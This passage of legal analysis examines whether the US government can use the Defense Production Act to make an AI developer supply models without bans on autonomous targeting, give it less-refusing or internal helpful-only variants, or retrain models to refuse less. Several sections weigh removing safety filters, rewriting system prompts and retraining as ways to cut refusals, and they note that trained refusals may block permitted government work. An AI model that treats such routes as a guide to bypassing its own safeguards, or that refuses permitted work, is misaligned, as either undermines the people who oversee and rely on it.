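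The government would also have little past practice to cite. Commerce wrote in 2014 that it had taken no allocation action in decades. In 1953, Congress had ended most uses of the power in the civilian market. A more typical recent use of the Act is to pay for production under Title III. *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), for example, announced up to $150 million under that title.

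A statute remains law even if it goes unused, but a judge may be wary of applying an old phrase in a broad new way. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress before accepting an agency's claim to vast power. The government can fairly answer that Congress wrote the Act to direct private industry, and that an order to one company is hardly vast. It would have more difficulty answering the objection that there is no shortage.

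### What striking the limit changes

Suppose the government wins and the developer has to supply the model without the contract's ban on autonomous targeting. The developer can no longer terminate the contract or claim damages when an officer uses the model to choose targets. But the model is as likely as before to refuse the officer's request.

A court is unlikely to read the ban back into the contract. *Hercules Incorporated v. the United States* (Schall, 1994), a Federal Circuit opinion, describes how the Wm. T. Thompson Company declined to bid for a contract to make the herbicide Agent Orange, and the government then invoked the Act to require the company to supply it. Another manufacturer, Hercules, later argued that the government had made an implied promise to use the herbicide with due care. The Claims Court found no such promise because the circumstances did not show that both sides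 had agreed to one, and the Federal Circuit affirmed.

In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court took the same approach to Thompson's claim that the government had implicitly agreed to cover its losses. The court looked at what the parties had in fact agreed and rejected the claim by six votes to two, even though Thompson had made the herbicide under threat of civil and criminal fines. The department would face the same test if it argued that a developer forced to supply a model had implicitly promised that the model would answer every request.

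An order that strikes only the use limit therefore affects developers very differently. Suppose two developers' contracts ban autonomous targeting, but one developer relies on the contract to enforce the ban and the other relies on training. The first developer's model refuses 5 per cent of targeting requests, and the second's refuses 95 per cent. If an order removes the ban from both contracts and the department then sends each model 200 such requests, it can expect about 190 answers from the first and 10 from the second. The second developer keeps most of its protection because the order leaves its model's training unchanged.

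Lee and colleagues argue that safety built into a model constrains its behaviour under pressure, while contractual language alone often does not. They also ask whether the government objects to the safeguards themselves or to a supplier's independent control over them. If it objects to the control, striking use limits from a contract will achieve little against a developer that exercises it through training. Orders that strike use limits would also give other developers a reason to move their limits from contracts into model weights. Because trained refusals are imprecise, the department could end up with models that refuse more of its permitted work.

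### Refusals added after the order

A refusal that the model produced before the order is part of the product the department chose. If the refusal first appears after the order, a court may suspect that the developer has reimposed the ban in another form. The risk is greater with hosted models, because the developer can quickly change the version or the safety filter. A static model on the department's own systems changes only when the department approves a new version.

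The rules against discrimination require different comparisons for rated orders and allocation orders. For a rated order, § 700.13(a)(2) forbids discrimination "in any manner" and gives the example of terms that differ from those of comparable unrated orders, so the comparison is between customers. A developer that installed a new filter only on the department's account would probably break this rule, even if the filter is not a term. A developer that released a new version to every customer probably would not. For an allocation order, the comparison under § 700.35(b) is between the supplier's terms before and after the order, so a restriction added for everyone could still break that rule if a court treated it as a term.

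A general release can also be a deliberate evasion, so a judge should check whether the new refusals match the ban that the order removed. If the refusal rate rises from 20 to 95 per cent for targeting requests but stays at 2 per cent for other military requests, the change is unlikely to be an accident. A small rise across many subjects looks more like a side effect of training. The company's records also matter, because a change that engineers planned before the order is easier to defend than one the legal department requested a week after it.

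The developer may have a good reason for the change, such as discovering that the model mistakes hospitals for barracks. It should explain that reason to the department before releasing the new version. If a court finds that the developer was evading the order, it could order the developer to supply the earlier version again. The developer will usually still have that version, so no one would need to retrain a model.

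## Apply the non-discrimination rule to models made for particular customers

A developer may sell several versions of its model that refuse different things. Its commercial model might decline most questions about weapons, while a government version answers more of them. It might offer a third version to a few chosen organisations and keep another, trained without refusals, for its own tests. A department that places a rated order may want a version that refuses less. Under the priorities regulation, whether it can insist on one depends largely on what the developer already supplies to others, and on what terms.

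### A floor set by other customers' orders

Under § 700.13(a)(2), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a supplier must not treat rated orders worse than others "in any manner". The rule gives two examples, which are charging higher prices and setting terms that differ from those of "comparable unrated orders". The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) already contained this rule, many years before commercial language models existed.

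The rule requires a developer to treat a rated order as well as other customers' orders, but does not require better treatment. If a bank pays $30 per million words and gets 90 days' notice before the developer withdraws a version, the department can demand the same price and notice for a similar order. The department cannot use this rule to get a model that refuses no requests about explosives if the bank's model refuses 5 per cent of them.

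Commerce's guidance supports that reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), a list of frequently asked questions from the Commerce agency that runs the system, says the regulation "is not meant to secure a price advantage". A supplier may include in its price any extra costs of meeting a rated order's delivery date. A developer that rents more computers to serve the department on time could therefore charge the department more than it charges the bank, but it could not add a surcharge because it dislikes the work.

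Neither § 700.13 nor the bureau's guidance defines "comparable", and there is little in past practice to clarify it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), the Defense Department rates about 400,000 contracts a year, and suppliers pass the ratings on in about 400,000 more. Some of those buyers and sellers must have disagreed about what counts as comparable, but they probably settled most disputes informally. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reported in a February notice that it had issued no subpoena, demand for information or inspection authorisation under the system in over a decade. A lawyer should still check for court decisions that interpret the word.

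A sensible test is whether the differences between two orders would ordinarily lead the supplier to set different terms. Quantity, duration, security requirements and intended use could all be such differences. The rating itself could not, because a supplier could then use it to justify worse terms for any rated order.

Price discrimination law offers a rough guide to when two products are the same. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 applies to sales of goods "of like grade and quality". In *FTC v. Borden* (1966), the Supreme Court held that evaporated milk was of the same grade whether it carried Borden's label or a grocer's. By analogy, two customers who run the same weights have the same model, whatever the developer calls it. A version with different weights that refuses different requests is more like a different grade. The Act covers goods, not services, and does not govern rated orders,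 so it is only a guide here.

### Whether a difference in refusals is discrimination

The rule probably covers trained refusals, even though they are usually not terms, because the words "in any manner such as" make prices and terms examples of a wider ban. Suppose a developer sends the department's requests to an old model that refuses often, while similar customers get the new one at the same price. The developer has treated the rated order worse, even if neither contract mentions refusals.

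The developer could reply that a court should read the general words in light of the examples, which both concern the commercial bargain. But product quality is part of that bargain too. A steel mill that charged everyone the same price but sent its worst steel to rated customers would be discriminating against them.

However, the comparison has to use the same requests for both customers. Suppose a model refuses 60 per cent of targeting requests and 1 per cent of all others, whoever sends them. If a commercial customer sends 1,000 requests, five of them about targeting, it can expect about 13 refusals. If the department sends 1,000 requests, 400 of them about targeting, it can expect about 246. The department would get about 19 times as many refusals even though the model treats both customers identically.

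The department could argue that "any manner" covers a uniform practice that falls more heavily on rated orders. But the only remedy would be to give the department a model that refuses it less than other customers, and the rule does not require better treatment.

The rule is harder to apply if the model's answers depend on who is asking. A system prompt that identifies the user as an army officer may make a refusal more or less likely. If a model explains a nerve agent's symptoms to a hospital but not to an army medical unit, the developer can say that it gave both customers the same weights. It can add that an army unit with an unrated order would get the same refusals, and that the rule protects rated orders, not military customers. The department can answer that the hospital's order is comparable because both customers need the same information for the same purpose. The department has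 the better argument here, but its argument would be weaker if the user's identity suggested a different use for the answer, since intended use is a reason to treat two orders differently.

### The ordinary commercial model

For the commercial model, the department can demand the version, filter settings, price and support that a similar business customer gets. The developer can meet that demand by supplying the same model, including its refusals. Whether it has done so depends on whether the department's account runs the same weights, filters and system prompt as that customer's, which the developer's configuration records should show.

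Many developers adjust their commercial product for a customer that has a good reason to ask, and each adjustment may become a new standard for judging how they treat rated orders. Anthropic made such an adjustment after its commercial model refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025. If the CDC had placed a rated order, the non-discrimination rule alone would not have entitled it to the adjustment unless Anthropic had already made a similar one for a similar customer. Once Anthropic had made the adjustment for the CDC, another public health agency with a rated order could have cited it when asking for a similar change.

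Anthropic would probably reply that the change was specific to the CDC. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company enabled use "in a manner appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise". That is a reasonable answer to an agency without trained biologists, but a weak one to an army laboratory that studies the same pathogens. The CDC's arrangement would not be a relevant comparison for an office that selects bombing targets.

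### A government version that refuses less

If a developer already sells a government version of its model, the department can demand that version instead of the commercial one. The department must name the version or describe it clearly in its order, because a developer that receives an order for its commercial model does not discriminate by supplying that model. Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that it had reserved Claude Gov for one customer, because in August 2025 the company and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

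Anthropic's better answer would be about contract terms. The closest comparison is the department's earlier orders, and the usage policy for that work always contained Anthropic's two bans. Under the non-discrimination rule, the department could therefore demand Claude Gov only with those bans. The outcome depends on who has received Claude Gov and what they agreed to in return. If Anthropic had waived a ban for another national security agency, the department could ask for the same waiver.

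Price could be disputed when one customer has paid for the training. Suppose an intelligence agency pays $3 million to have a custom variant trained and $1 million a year to use it. The developer could quote the department the same $4 million for the first year and say it was treating both alike. The department would object that it was being charged for training the agency had already paid for. If a later unrated customer had paid only the yearly fee, the department could probably insist on that price.

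The agency's contract might also promise that nobody else will get the variant. Section 700.13(c) does not make such a promise a ground for rejecting a rated order. Under section 707 of the Act, as the bureau explains it, a company is not liable for damages for an act that results from complying with the regulation. The agency would therefore struggle to win damages if the company broke the promise to fill a valid rated order. A variant trained on the agency's secret data is a harder case, because the model might reveal that data to people without clearance.

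### A cyber model for selected organisations

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive cybersecurity work. It later extended access to government partners. Judge Lin cites news reports from about the same time that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model.

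The department could demand Mythos on the terms that existing partners have. Its absence from the list would not matter, because guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a company to accept rated orders even from a buyer it has never dealt with. Anthropic would also find it hard to argue that Mythos is something it does not supply. The bureau's *Department of Commerce (DOC) Step-by-Step Guide* (2025) allows that objection only if the supplier does not discriminate among customers, and a supplier that gives a model to some organisations but denies it to similar ones risks discriminating.

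Anthropic could answer that it chose its partners for a purpose. If each partner agreed to use Mythos only to find and fix software flaws, an order for the same defensive work is comparable to theirs, but an order for breaking into foreign networks is not. This answer depends on whether Anthropic applied consistent criteria before the order arrived. Written criteria and a record of rejecting other applicants who failed them would be good evidence that it did.

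The reason for the restriction also matters. If Anthropic limits access because the model is dangerous when used carelessly, it can demand the same precautions from the department as from everyone else. If it limits access because it has too few computers or staff to serve more organisations, the priority power applies fully. Anthropic can't reject a rated order just because an unrated customer came first, so it might have to make a partner wait.

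If partners get free access, the department could call any charge a higher price. Anthropic could reply that a donation does not fill an order, so there is no similar unrated order to compare its price with. That reply is plausible for a short research programme, but less so if the partners signed contracts and came to rely on the service.

### An internal model without refusals

Developers also make models that refuse almost nothing, to measure what a model could do if someone bypassed its refusals. While testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used several "helpful-only" snapshots, which are copies saved during development with safeguards and harmlessness training removed. The department might prefer such a model to any product on sale. It could argue that it was asking for an existing item that required no new training.

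The non-discrimination rule gives the department little help, because no outside customer has an order to compare with its own. Section 700.13(c)(3) also gives the developer a specific ground for rejection. It covers an item that the supplier makes or obtains solely for its own use, and for which "no orders have been filled for two years" when the rated order arrives. A supplier that has sold some of these items in the past two years must accept rated orders only up to the amount it sold or the share of its output that it sold, "whichever is greater". Commerce can override this ground, like the others, by directing otherwise. FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders* reproduces the general condition that the supplier must not discriminate among customers.

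An internal test model fits the first part of this ground well. The two-year condition is harder to apply because few snapshots are two years old. The more natural reading is that the supplier must have filled no orders during the previous two years, so a model meets the condition even if it did not exist for most of that time. The government could argue instead that a three-month-old model has not gone two years without an order.

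The government could also define the item more broadly. If the developer sold a refusal-free version of last year's model, the government would say that this year's version is the same item with improvements. The bureau faced a similar question about a raw material whose maker had changed its specifications. It said it could not tell whether the old and new materials were the same item without knowing the inputs and manufacturing procedures. For a model, these would be the training data and the stages of training. Two models with different data and abilities look like different items, while two snapshots taken a week apart during the same training run look like the same item.

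Whether the developer supplies weights or hosted access may also matter. The ground for refusing to supply what a company does not offer covers both an item and "a service not performed", but the own-use ground mentions only an item. The Transportation Department's parallel rule in the eCFR covers an "item or service", so the drafters of these rules knew how to include both. If the order is for the weights, the developer can invoke the own-use ground. If it is for hosted access, the developer would do better to say that it does not perform that service.

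The government could object to that alternative too. If everything a company had never sold counted as not supplied, the own-use ground would be almost redundant. A court might therefore apply only the own-use ground, with its two-year condition, to things a company makes for itself. The developer could reply that the own-use ground still caps the orders a company must accept after occasional sales. The bureau's training slides also favour the developer, since they describe the duty to accept as covering items the company "normally supplies". The outcome depends on whether anyone outside the company has obtained the model. If no one has, the developer can reject the order by default on either ground.

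### The same model on loan to an evaluator

Suppose the developer gives an outside laboratory six weeks' access to the refusal-free model to test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The department then orders the model and argues that the developer has filled an order for it within the past two years.

The regulation's wording supports the developer's position if the developer pays the laboratory for the testing. The bureau's training slides describe a rated order as a prime contract, a subcontract or a purchase order, and an unrated order is presumably the same kind of document without the rating. The laboratory has not ordered the model, just as a crash-test centre does not order a car when a carmaker pays it to test a prototype. The model also remains in the developer's own use, because the laboratory is working on the developer's behalf.

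If the laboratory pays for access and uses the model for its own research, it looks like a customer whose order the developer has filled. Many evaluations could be harder to classify. For example, a laboratory might pay nothing but agree to share its results, and the government could call that an exchange of access for a report. The deciding facts are who asked for what, who paid, and whether the laboratory could use the model for its own purposes.

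Commerce recently defined "sale" very broadly in another order. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) describes an allocation order of August 2026 that restricts exports of certain critical minerals until August 2027. According to the trade publication Skillings, the order counts deliveries to affiliates, and even transfers between branches of one company, as sales. The government could cite this as evidence of how Commerce understands the word. The developer could reply, more persuasively, that Commerce had to write a special definition because the ordinary meaning of "sale" does not cover these transactions.

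The own-use ground also has a gap in its wording. It depends on whether the supplier has *filled orders*, but the limited duty that follows depends on what the supplier has *sold*. A free loan might count as a filled order without being a sale. The government could then argue that the developer can no longer use this ground and must accept the rated order in full. But a company that lent a model once would then have to accept more of a rated order than a company that sold it, which makes little sense. The developer can also point to the Energy Department's version in the Code of Federal Regulations, which counts having "provided similar services" as well as sales, though Commerce's rule omits those words.

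If the developer did sell access, the size of its duty depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose it ran the model for 10,000 machine-hours in the past two years and sold 200 of them, or 2 per cent, to the laboratory. If it plans to run the model for 50,000 hours over the period of the rated order, the department could demand 2 per cent of those, or 1,000 hours, on one reading of "whichever is greater". That might be too little for a large military programme. But if the developer sold the laboratory a copy of the weights, the department could demand one copy, which would be enough for almost anything it wanted to do. The drafters were thinking of goods that a buyer uses up or wears out, and the cap hardly limits an order for software.

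Even if the evaluator's access counts as an order, the non-discrimination rule might still give the department comparable treatment, which would be six weeks of testing under the laboratory's security conditions. The department could use that access to study the model, but not to plan strikes with it.

### The cost of making an exception

Selling a less restricted variant therefore makes it harder for the developer to refuse later orders for it from any authorised buyer with a similar need, even though the contract does not mention this effect. Before the sale, the developer can reject a rated order for the variant as something it does not supply. The first sale does not have to be a rated order, so one agency could negotiate for the variant as a willing customer and another could then demand it under the Act.

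A developer that worries about this may decline to make variants, even for uses it supports. A public health agency that needs fewer refusals about pathogens might have to use the commercial model. Outside evaluators, who are among the people best placed to discover what refusal-free models can do, could lose access to them. A developer could reduce the risk by hiring an evaluator as its contractor and keeping the model on the developer's own servers, but the evaluator would then be less independent.

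The incentive is probably weak for a company that wants defence business, since it would be glad to sell the variant again. It is strongest for a company that objects to particular military uses and has so far been able to say that nobody can buy a model for those uses. Refusing to sell variants would not fully protect even that company, because Commerce can direct it to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

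How the developer restricts the variant matters more than how many customers buy it. A rated buyer can demand the variant only on the terms that comparable buyers accepted, so a ban that appears in every contract would normally bind the rated buyer too. But a developer might train most refusals out of a government version and rely on the contract to prevent autonomous targeting. The department could then use the non-discrimination rule to obtain that version, and ask Commerce to direct the developer to accept an order without the ban. If the direction survived a court challenge, little in the contract or the weights would stop the officer in the autonomous strike case from getting a ranking of the sites.

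## Decide whether the seller must make a model that refuses less

Suppose every version of a developer's model declines to rank sites for an autonomous strike, and nobody outside the company has ever had one that complies. The contract no longer forbids the request. The department places a rated order for "Version 4, modified to decline no more than 5 per cent of lawful targeting requests". To fill the order, the developer would have to train a new model.

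The government would find an order to make a model that refuses less harder to defend than a change of terms or a demand for a variant that other customers already have. The developer can reject such an order by default. To override the rejection, the government needs a direction from Commerce, whose own guidance is against it, and authority from a statute that does not mention new products.

### The ground for products a company does not supply

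Section 700.13(c)(2) lets a company reject a rated order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Commerce kept this wording from the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) when it revised the regulation in 2024. According to the Federal Register, the revised regulation uses "item" to mean any industrial resource, including services and materials. The developer therefore does not have to decide whether a retrained model is a thing or a service before it rejects the order.

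Under this wording, the company's actual practice matters, not its ability. The parallel Agriculture Department rule in the eCFR is less favorable to suppliers because it covers only a service "not capable of being performed", and the Transportation Department's rule, also in the eCFR, uses the same phrase. A developer with engineers, computers and the original training data could hardly claim to be incapable of further training. Under Commerce's rule, it needs to show only that it does not do this kind of training for customers.

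Like the other grounds, this one applies "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Commerce would most obviously do that by issuing a directive. The *Directives* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to comply with directives and gives them priority even over DX orders. The section doesn't limit the kind of action a directive can require, so a government lawyer could argue that Commerce can simply direct the developer to accept the order.

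Commerce's guidance is a serious obstacle to that argument. The contractor who asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about a changed raw material wanted to make the supplier go back to the old one. The bureau answered that it "cannot compel a company to produce an item that it does not supply", and it made no exception for directives.

One way to reconcile the guidance with the regulation is to say that Commerce can override a rejection only if the product exists. Commerce could then make a company sell on unusual terms, or sell something the company had kept for its own use, but could not make it create a product. However, the words "unless otherwise directed" introduce all five grounds, and this reading gives them almost no effect on this one. The government would add that the bureau was describing the default position and, correctly, that a list of answers on a website cannot amend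 a regulation. But since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have decided for themselves what a statute means, and an agency's view carries weight mainly if it is well reasoned and consistent. Commerce's view would not be consistent if it directed one AI developer to do the opposite of what the bureau tells every manufacturer.

The department would also have to justify its request before Commerce acted. When state governments and infrastructure operators request special priorities assistance under Commerce's system, FEMA, the federal disaster agency, advises them to confirm that no ground for rejection applies and to show that nothing else could serve the same purpose. A department that faced similar expectations would have difficulty showing this if another company's model already ranked the sites.

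### Who holds the broad reading

The broad reading of the Act lets the government make a company accept an order for something it does not ordinarily produce. Rozenshtein attributes this view to FEMA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, citing James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Baker (2021) wrote more cautiously in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that statements on the two agencies' websites "seem to take the view" that companies must accept such contracts, but he did not quote the statements.

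FEMA's own documents mostly support the opposite reading. *Information for Contractors About Priority Rated Orders* tells a business to accept a rated order if the material or service is "normally sold by that business" and it can meet the delivery terms. It also lists not supplying the item as a permitted reason for rejection.

FEMA had a good opportunity to adopt the broad reading in May 2020, when it wrote its own priorities regulation early in the coronavirus pandemic. *Emergency Management Priorities and Allocations System (EMPAS)* (2020) explains that, when choosing between competing provisions, the agency favoured those that gave it "the greatest flexibility and speed". FEMA still kept Commerce's grounds for rejection. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack does add "unless otherwise directed by FEMA", so the agency may have thought it could compel a new product in an extreme case. But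 the regulation would not show a court that the agency had a settled practice of doing so.

Baker's example from the pandemic does not supply one either. General Motors and Ford did not ordinarily make ventilators, but they worked with companies that did.

Rozenshtein also cites Baker for the opposite view, that the text does not go as far as the agencies think. Baker himself concludes only that the Act is unclear, even on whether a company must accept a new contract for its usual products. He thinks it can be read either way, because "performance under contracts or orders" suggests an existing contract while "acceptance" suggests a new one. He advises Congress that if it intends companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", together with rules on liability. A developer can cite Baker to show that the present Act is ambiguous,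 but must still explain why the ambiguity should count in its favour.

### New products in the text of the Act

The government's strongest textual support is the clause on compelled acceptance, which applies to any person the president finds "capable" of performing the order. If Congress had meant only products that a company already sells, a finding of capability might seem unnecessary. A developer that trained Version 4 to decline targeting requests is very probably capable of training it to accept most of them.

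But the finding matters even for ordinary products, because a mill that sells armour plate may still be unable to roll enough of it by June. The developer can also argue that the clause is meant to assure priority, and that there is no queue for a product nobody makes. The government could reply that the queue is for the developer's engineers and computers, which are busy training commercial models, and that its order would put the military variant first. The reply has some force, although it would let the government use a power over the sequence of a company's work to decide what that work is.

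Title III of the Act gives the developer a better structural argument. It lets the government offer loans, purchase commitments and subsidies to create industrial capacity. As Baker describes it, the president must first determine, among other things, that industry "cannot or will not" provide the capacity in a reasonable time without that help. Congress therefore considered companies that will not make what the country needs, and in Title III it chose to offer them money. This makes it less likely that Title I's few words about assuring priority include a general power to order companies to create new products. It does not prove that Title I excludes compulsion, since Congress can provide both incentives and compulsion for the same purpose.

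The government can also argue that retraining is a service under the Act, which defines services to include work needed for the "development" of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein expects the government to make this argument. Commerce copied the definition into its regulation in 2024, so the argument is available under both the Act and the regulation.

The argument shows that a development contract can carry a priority rating. Defence firms have long worked under rated contracts to develop weapons that did not exist when they signed. But the argument does not show that a company must accept such a contract if it never offered to do the development. The definition describes what an order may be for, and a company may still reject an order for "a service not performed", whatever the service. The government would have a stronger case against a developer that sells further training as a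 service, in which customers supply examples and receive an adjusted model. The department could order that service and send its own examples. The developer would then have to rely on its ordinary conditions, such as a rule against examples that weaken the model's safeguards, and show that it enforces the rule against every customer.

Allocation offers another route, because a directive can divert services and facilities as well as materials. Commerce could perhaps tell a developer to move a data centre and the staff who run it from next year's commercial model to the department's variant. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Commerce would first need a plan that listed every affected source of supply and evaluated the effect on the civilian market. There would also have to be a shortage, as Commerce's policy requires. Even with the data centre diverted, somebody would still have to choose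 the examples, run the training and judge the results, and the regulation's list of things a directive can require does not include inventing a product.

The priority system's rules for accepting orders also suit experimental work badly. Under the bureau's guidance, a company may not accept a rated order conditionally. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. A shipyard can estimate when it will finish a hull, but a developer may not know whether any amount of training will bring refusals below 5 per cent without damaging something else. The developer still cannot accept the order on the condition that the training works.

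Section 700.18 in the Code of Federal Regulations bars rated orders for "any items related to the development of chemical or biological warfare capabilities" unless the president or the Defense Secretary has authorised the development. The department might therefore need that authorisation to order a model that no longer refuses requests about nerve agents, if it wanted the model for weapons work. An army laboratory that wanted the same model to design antidotes could argue that the bar does not apply.

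### The major questions doctrine

A developer would argue that even if the text could support the broad reading, a court should expect clearer language from Congress. The obvious recent authority is *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not allow him to impose tariffs on them. The situations look similar because in each a president relies on a general verb in an old emergency law for a power that the law does not name.

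Six justices agreed on the decision's result, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough. A developer should therefore put its textual arguments first and present the doctrine as a reason to resolve any remaining doubt in its favour.

The doctrine applies to claims of great economic and political significance, particularly new ones. Novelty is easy to show here: some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act as Hegseth threatened would be unprecedented (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Jones Walker described the threat as an attempt to make a company "redesign the safety architecture of its product" and called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history.

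Whether the order is significant enough for the doctrine to apply is more debatable, because it concerns one variant for one department and Rozenshtein concedes that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion in the Act. The government could also argue that courts should be more hesitant to apply the doctrine to national security. Justice Kavanaugh has argued for an exception of that kind, but the three justices who relied on the doctrine in the tariff case refused to exempt emergency powers from it.

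The outcome may depend on how the government describes the power it is claiming. A power to order any product from any company the president thinks could make it would be extremely broad, and a judge would notice that it covers car plants as well as AI laboratories. The government could instead claim that the president may order a modest adjustment to a product the company already makes. That claim is much narrower, and the doctrine may no longer apply, but the government would then have to show that the adjustment is modest.

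### From a setting to a new model

A developer can make a model refuse less in several ways, which take very different amounts of work. The table lists them from least work to most. Its classifications are arguments, since no court or agency has ruled on them.

| Change | What the developer does | Weights | Likely classification | Evidence that could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting already on offer | Selects it | Unchanged | Same item | The developer reserves it for a different kind of use |
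| Safety filter removed | Switches off or bypasses software | Unchanged | Same item, different configuration | The model cannot run without the filter |
| New system prompt | Writes new instructions, or lets the customer write them | Unchanged | Same item, different configuration | The new prompt needs months of design and testing |
| Further training | Trains the existing model on new examples and tests it again | Changed | New item | The developer routinely does this for customers |
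| New model | Starts training from the beginning | Replaced | New item | The contract already promises a successor |

The best place for the line is between configuration and training. The bureau's test for the raw material, which looked to inputs and manufacturing procedures, supports drawing it there. Switching off a filter or rewriting a system prompt changes neither the data nor the procedure that produced the model. Further training adds data and another stage of production. The Defense Department's practice also helps the developer. The department tests and approves each new Claude model before using it, so it treats changed weights as a new product on delivery and will find it awkward to argue otherwise when it places an order.

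A developer could argue that an unfiltered model is a service it does not perform. If a court accepted that, almost any supplier could avoid a rated order. A hotel could reject a rated order for a room without a minibar because all its rooms have one. This ground for rejection protects a company from having to make things, and removing a minibar does not make a new kind of room. The developer may still have good reasons to keep its filter, but it should argue that the filter is one of its regular terms or that removing it is dangerous, not that the unfiltered model is a different item.

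The government would try to draw the line much later. It could argue that training on a few hundred examples for an afternoon changes each weight only very slightly, and compare this to a carmaker painting some lorries green for the army. It could cite § 700.16(d), under which "a minor variation in size or design" before production starts does not turn an amended order into a new one. But that provision governs when a supplier must decide again whether to accept an order, and it assumes that the supplier has already agreed to make the product. An amendment that significantly alters the supplier's schedule counts as a new order, which the supplier may reject on the usual grounds.

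The comparison with paint also leaves out testing, which is most of the work. Green paint does not affect the brakes, so nobody has to retest them. Training a model to accept targeting requests may affect how it answers questions about explosives or poisons, so a careful developer would have to test the whole model before releasing it. The time its engineers spend on that testing is better evidence that the model is a new item than the size of the change to the weights.

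The line is only a presumption, and the developer's own business practice can shift it. If a company adjusts its weights for a new customer every week at listed prices, a court could fairly treat another adjustment as a configuration of what it sells. A single earlier variant is weaker evidence, because a developer can agree to make one without agreeing to make one for every customer who asks.

Judge Lin did not decide whether a filter or the weights had caused the refusals that led to Anthropic's adjustment for the CDC. If Anthropic's engineers only changed a filter or a system prompt, the adjustment is not evidence either way on whether the company retrains models for customers. If they trained the model further, the government could present that training as a service that Anthropic performs. A lawyer on either side should therefore ask for the engineering records.

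What the department can get depends heavily on where the line falls. Suppose that a filter blocks 40 per cent of its targeting requests and that the model declines 90 per cent of the rest. Of 1,000 requests, 600 reach the model and it answers 60. With the filter off and the same refusal rate, it answers 100. A new system prompt stating that the user is an authorised officer might lower the refusal rate to 70 per cent, which would raise the number of answers to 300. Further training that cut the rate to 5 per cent would raise the number to 950. On these invented figures, an order limited to configuration would give the department five times as many answers but leave 700 of its 1,000 requests unanswered.

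### The iPhone cases

No court has decided whether the Act covers the bottom half of that table, so both sides would look for analogies. Baker suggested in 2021 that the dispute between the FBI and Apple might provide "the model and the deterrent" for litigation over AI. That dispute involved several cases, although lawyers often treat it as one case about custom software. The two best known involved quite different demands.

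In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used but could not unlock it. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply software that would stop the phone from erasing its data after ten wrong passcodes, remove the delays between guesses, and let the FBI enter the guesses electronically. Apple had no such software. The FBI could not use its own because the phone would run only software that carried Apple's digital signature. Apple estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to produce the software.

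The order rested on the All Writs Act, which dates from 1789 and lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. Apple asked the judge to withdraw her order. Before she ruled on its objections, the FBI found another way into the phone and the government dropped the matter.

The Apple dispute closely resembles forced retraining. The government wanted the company to make a version of its own product without certain safeguards, and Apple objected to making it as much as to its use. The two sides also disagreed about whether this meant changing a product or creating a new one, as they would with retraining. The government described the software as a modest change for one phone, while Apple called it a new operating system. Because the judge never decided who was right, the case suggests how the arguments would go but not which would win.

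Apple did win a ruling in New York. Federal agents wanted data from a suspected drug dealer's phone, which ran an older version of Apple's software. Apple could extract some data from such phones without the passcode and had done so for investigators many times, so the government was not asking it to write anything new. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein still refused the request. Congress had considered requiring companies such as Apple to give this kind of help and had not done so. According to Rozenshtein, Orenstein concluded that the government was asking the court for a power that Congress had decided to withhold.

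A developer can cite this ruling against retraining to show that a judge was reluctant to conscript a private company. The work in that case was easy, and the judge made no holding about custom products. As Rozenshtein recognises, the reasoning also applies poorly to the Defense Production Act, which expressly compels some production, whereas the All Writs Act fills gaps in courts' powers and gives no substantive authority to compel production. Orenstein relied on what Congress had declined to do, so a developer would have to find a comparable occasion when Congress considered and rejected a power to order new products under Title I.

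The burden also differs. Apple would have written software for one phone and could have destroyed it afterwards, whereas a model that refuses less would stay in use, and the developer might have to maintain it for years. But a judge might expect more from a defence supplier, because it has chosen to do business with the department, while Apple's only connection with either investigation was that it had made the phone.

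Apple also raised a free speech objection, which needs separate treatment because it would apply even if the Act plainly authorised the order.

### The Agent Orange contracts

The government's best precedent comes from the Vietnam War and involves the same statute, the Defense Production Act. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the military wanted a herbicide to spray on forests and crops to deprive the enemy of cover and food. Between 1964 and 1968 it bought Agent Orange from several chemical companies through fixed-price contracts under the Act. It prescribed the formula and gave detailed manufacturing specifications. It also told the companies to mark each drum with a three-inch orange band and no other identification.

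The government's specifications thus governed both the drum's contents and its markings. One supplier, Thompson, had declined to bid before the government invoked the Act. In *Winters v. Diamond Shamrock* (1998), the Fifth Circuit considered whether a claim against the makers belonged in federal court. It found that the makers had acted under federal direction, relying on the detailed specifications, the compulsion to meet them, and the government's continuing supervision of the product's composition, packaging and delivery.

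These facts weaken any argument that the Act only lets the government go ahead of other buyers for products a company already sells. The military ordered a mixture made to its own formula, in drums without the usual labels, rather than the weedkiller that farmers bought. At least one company supplied the mixture unwillingly. A government lawyer would argue that a model trained to a military specification is the same kind of product.

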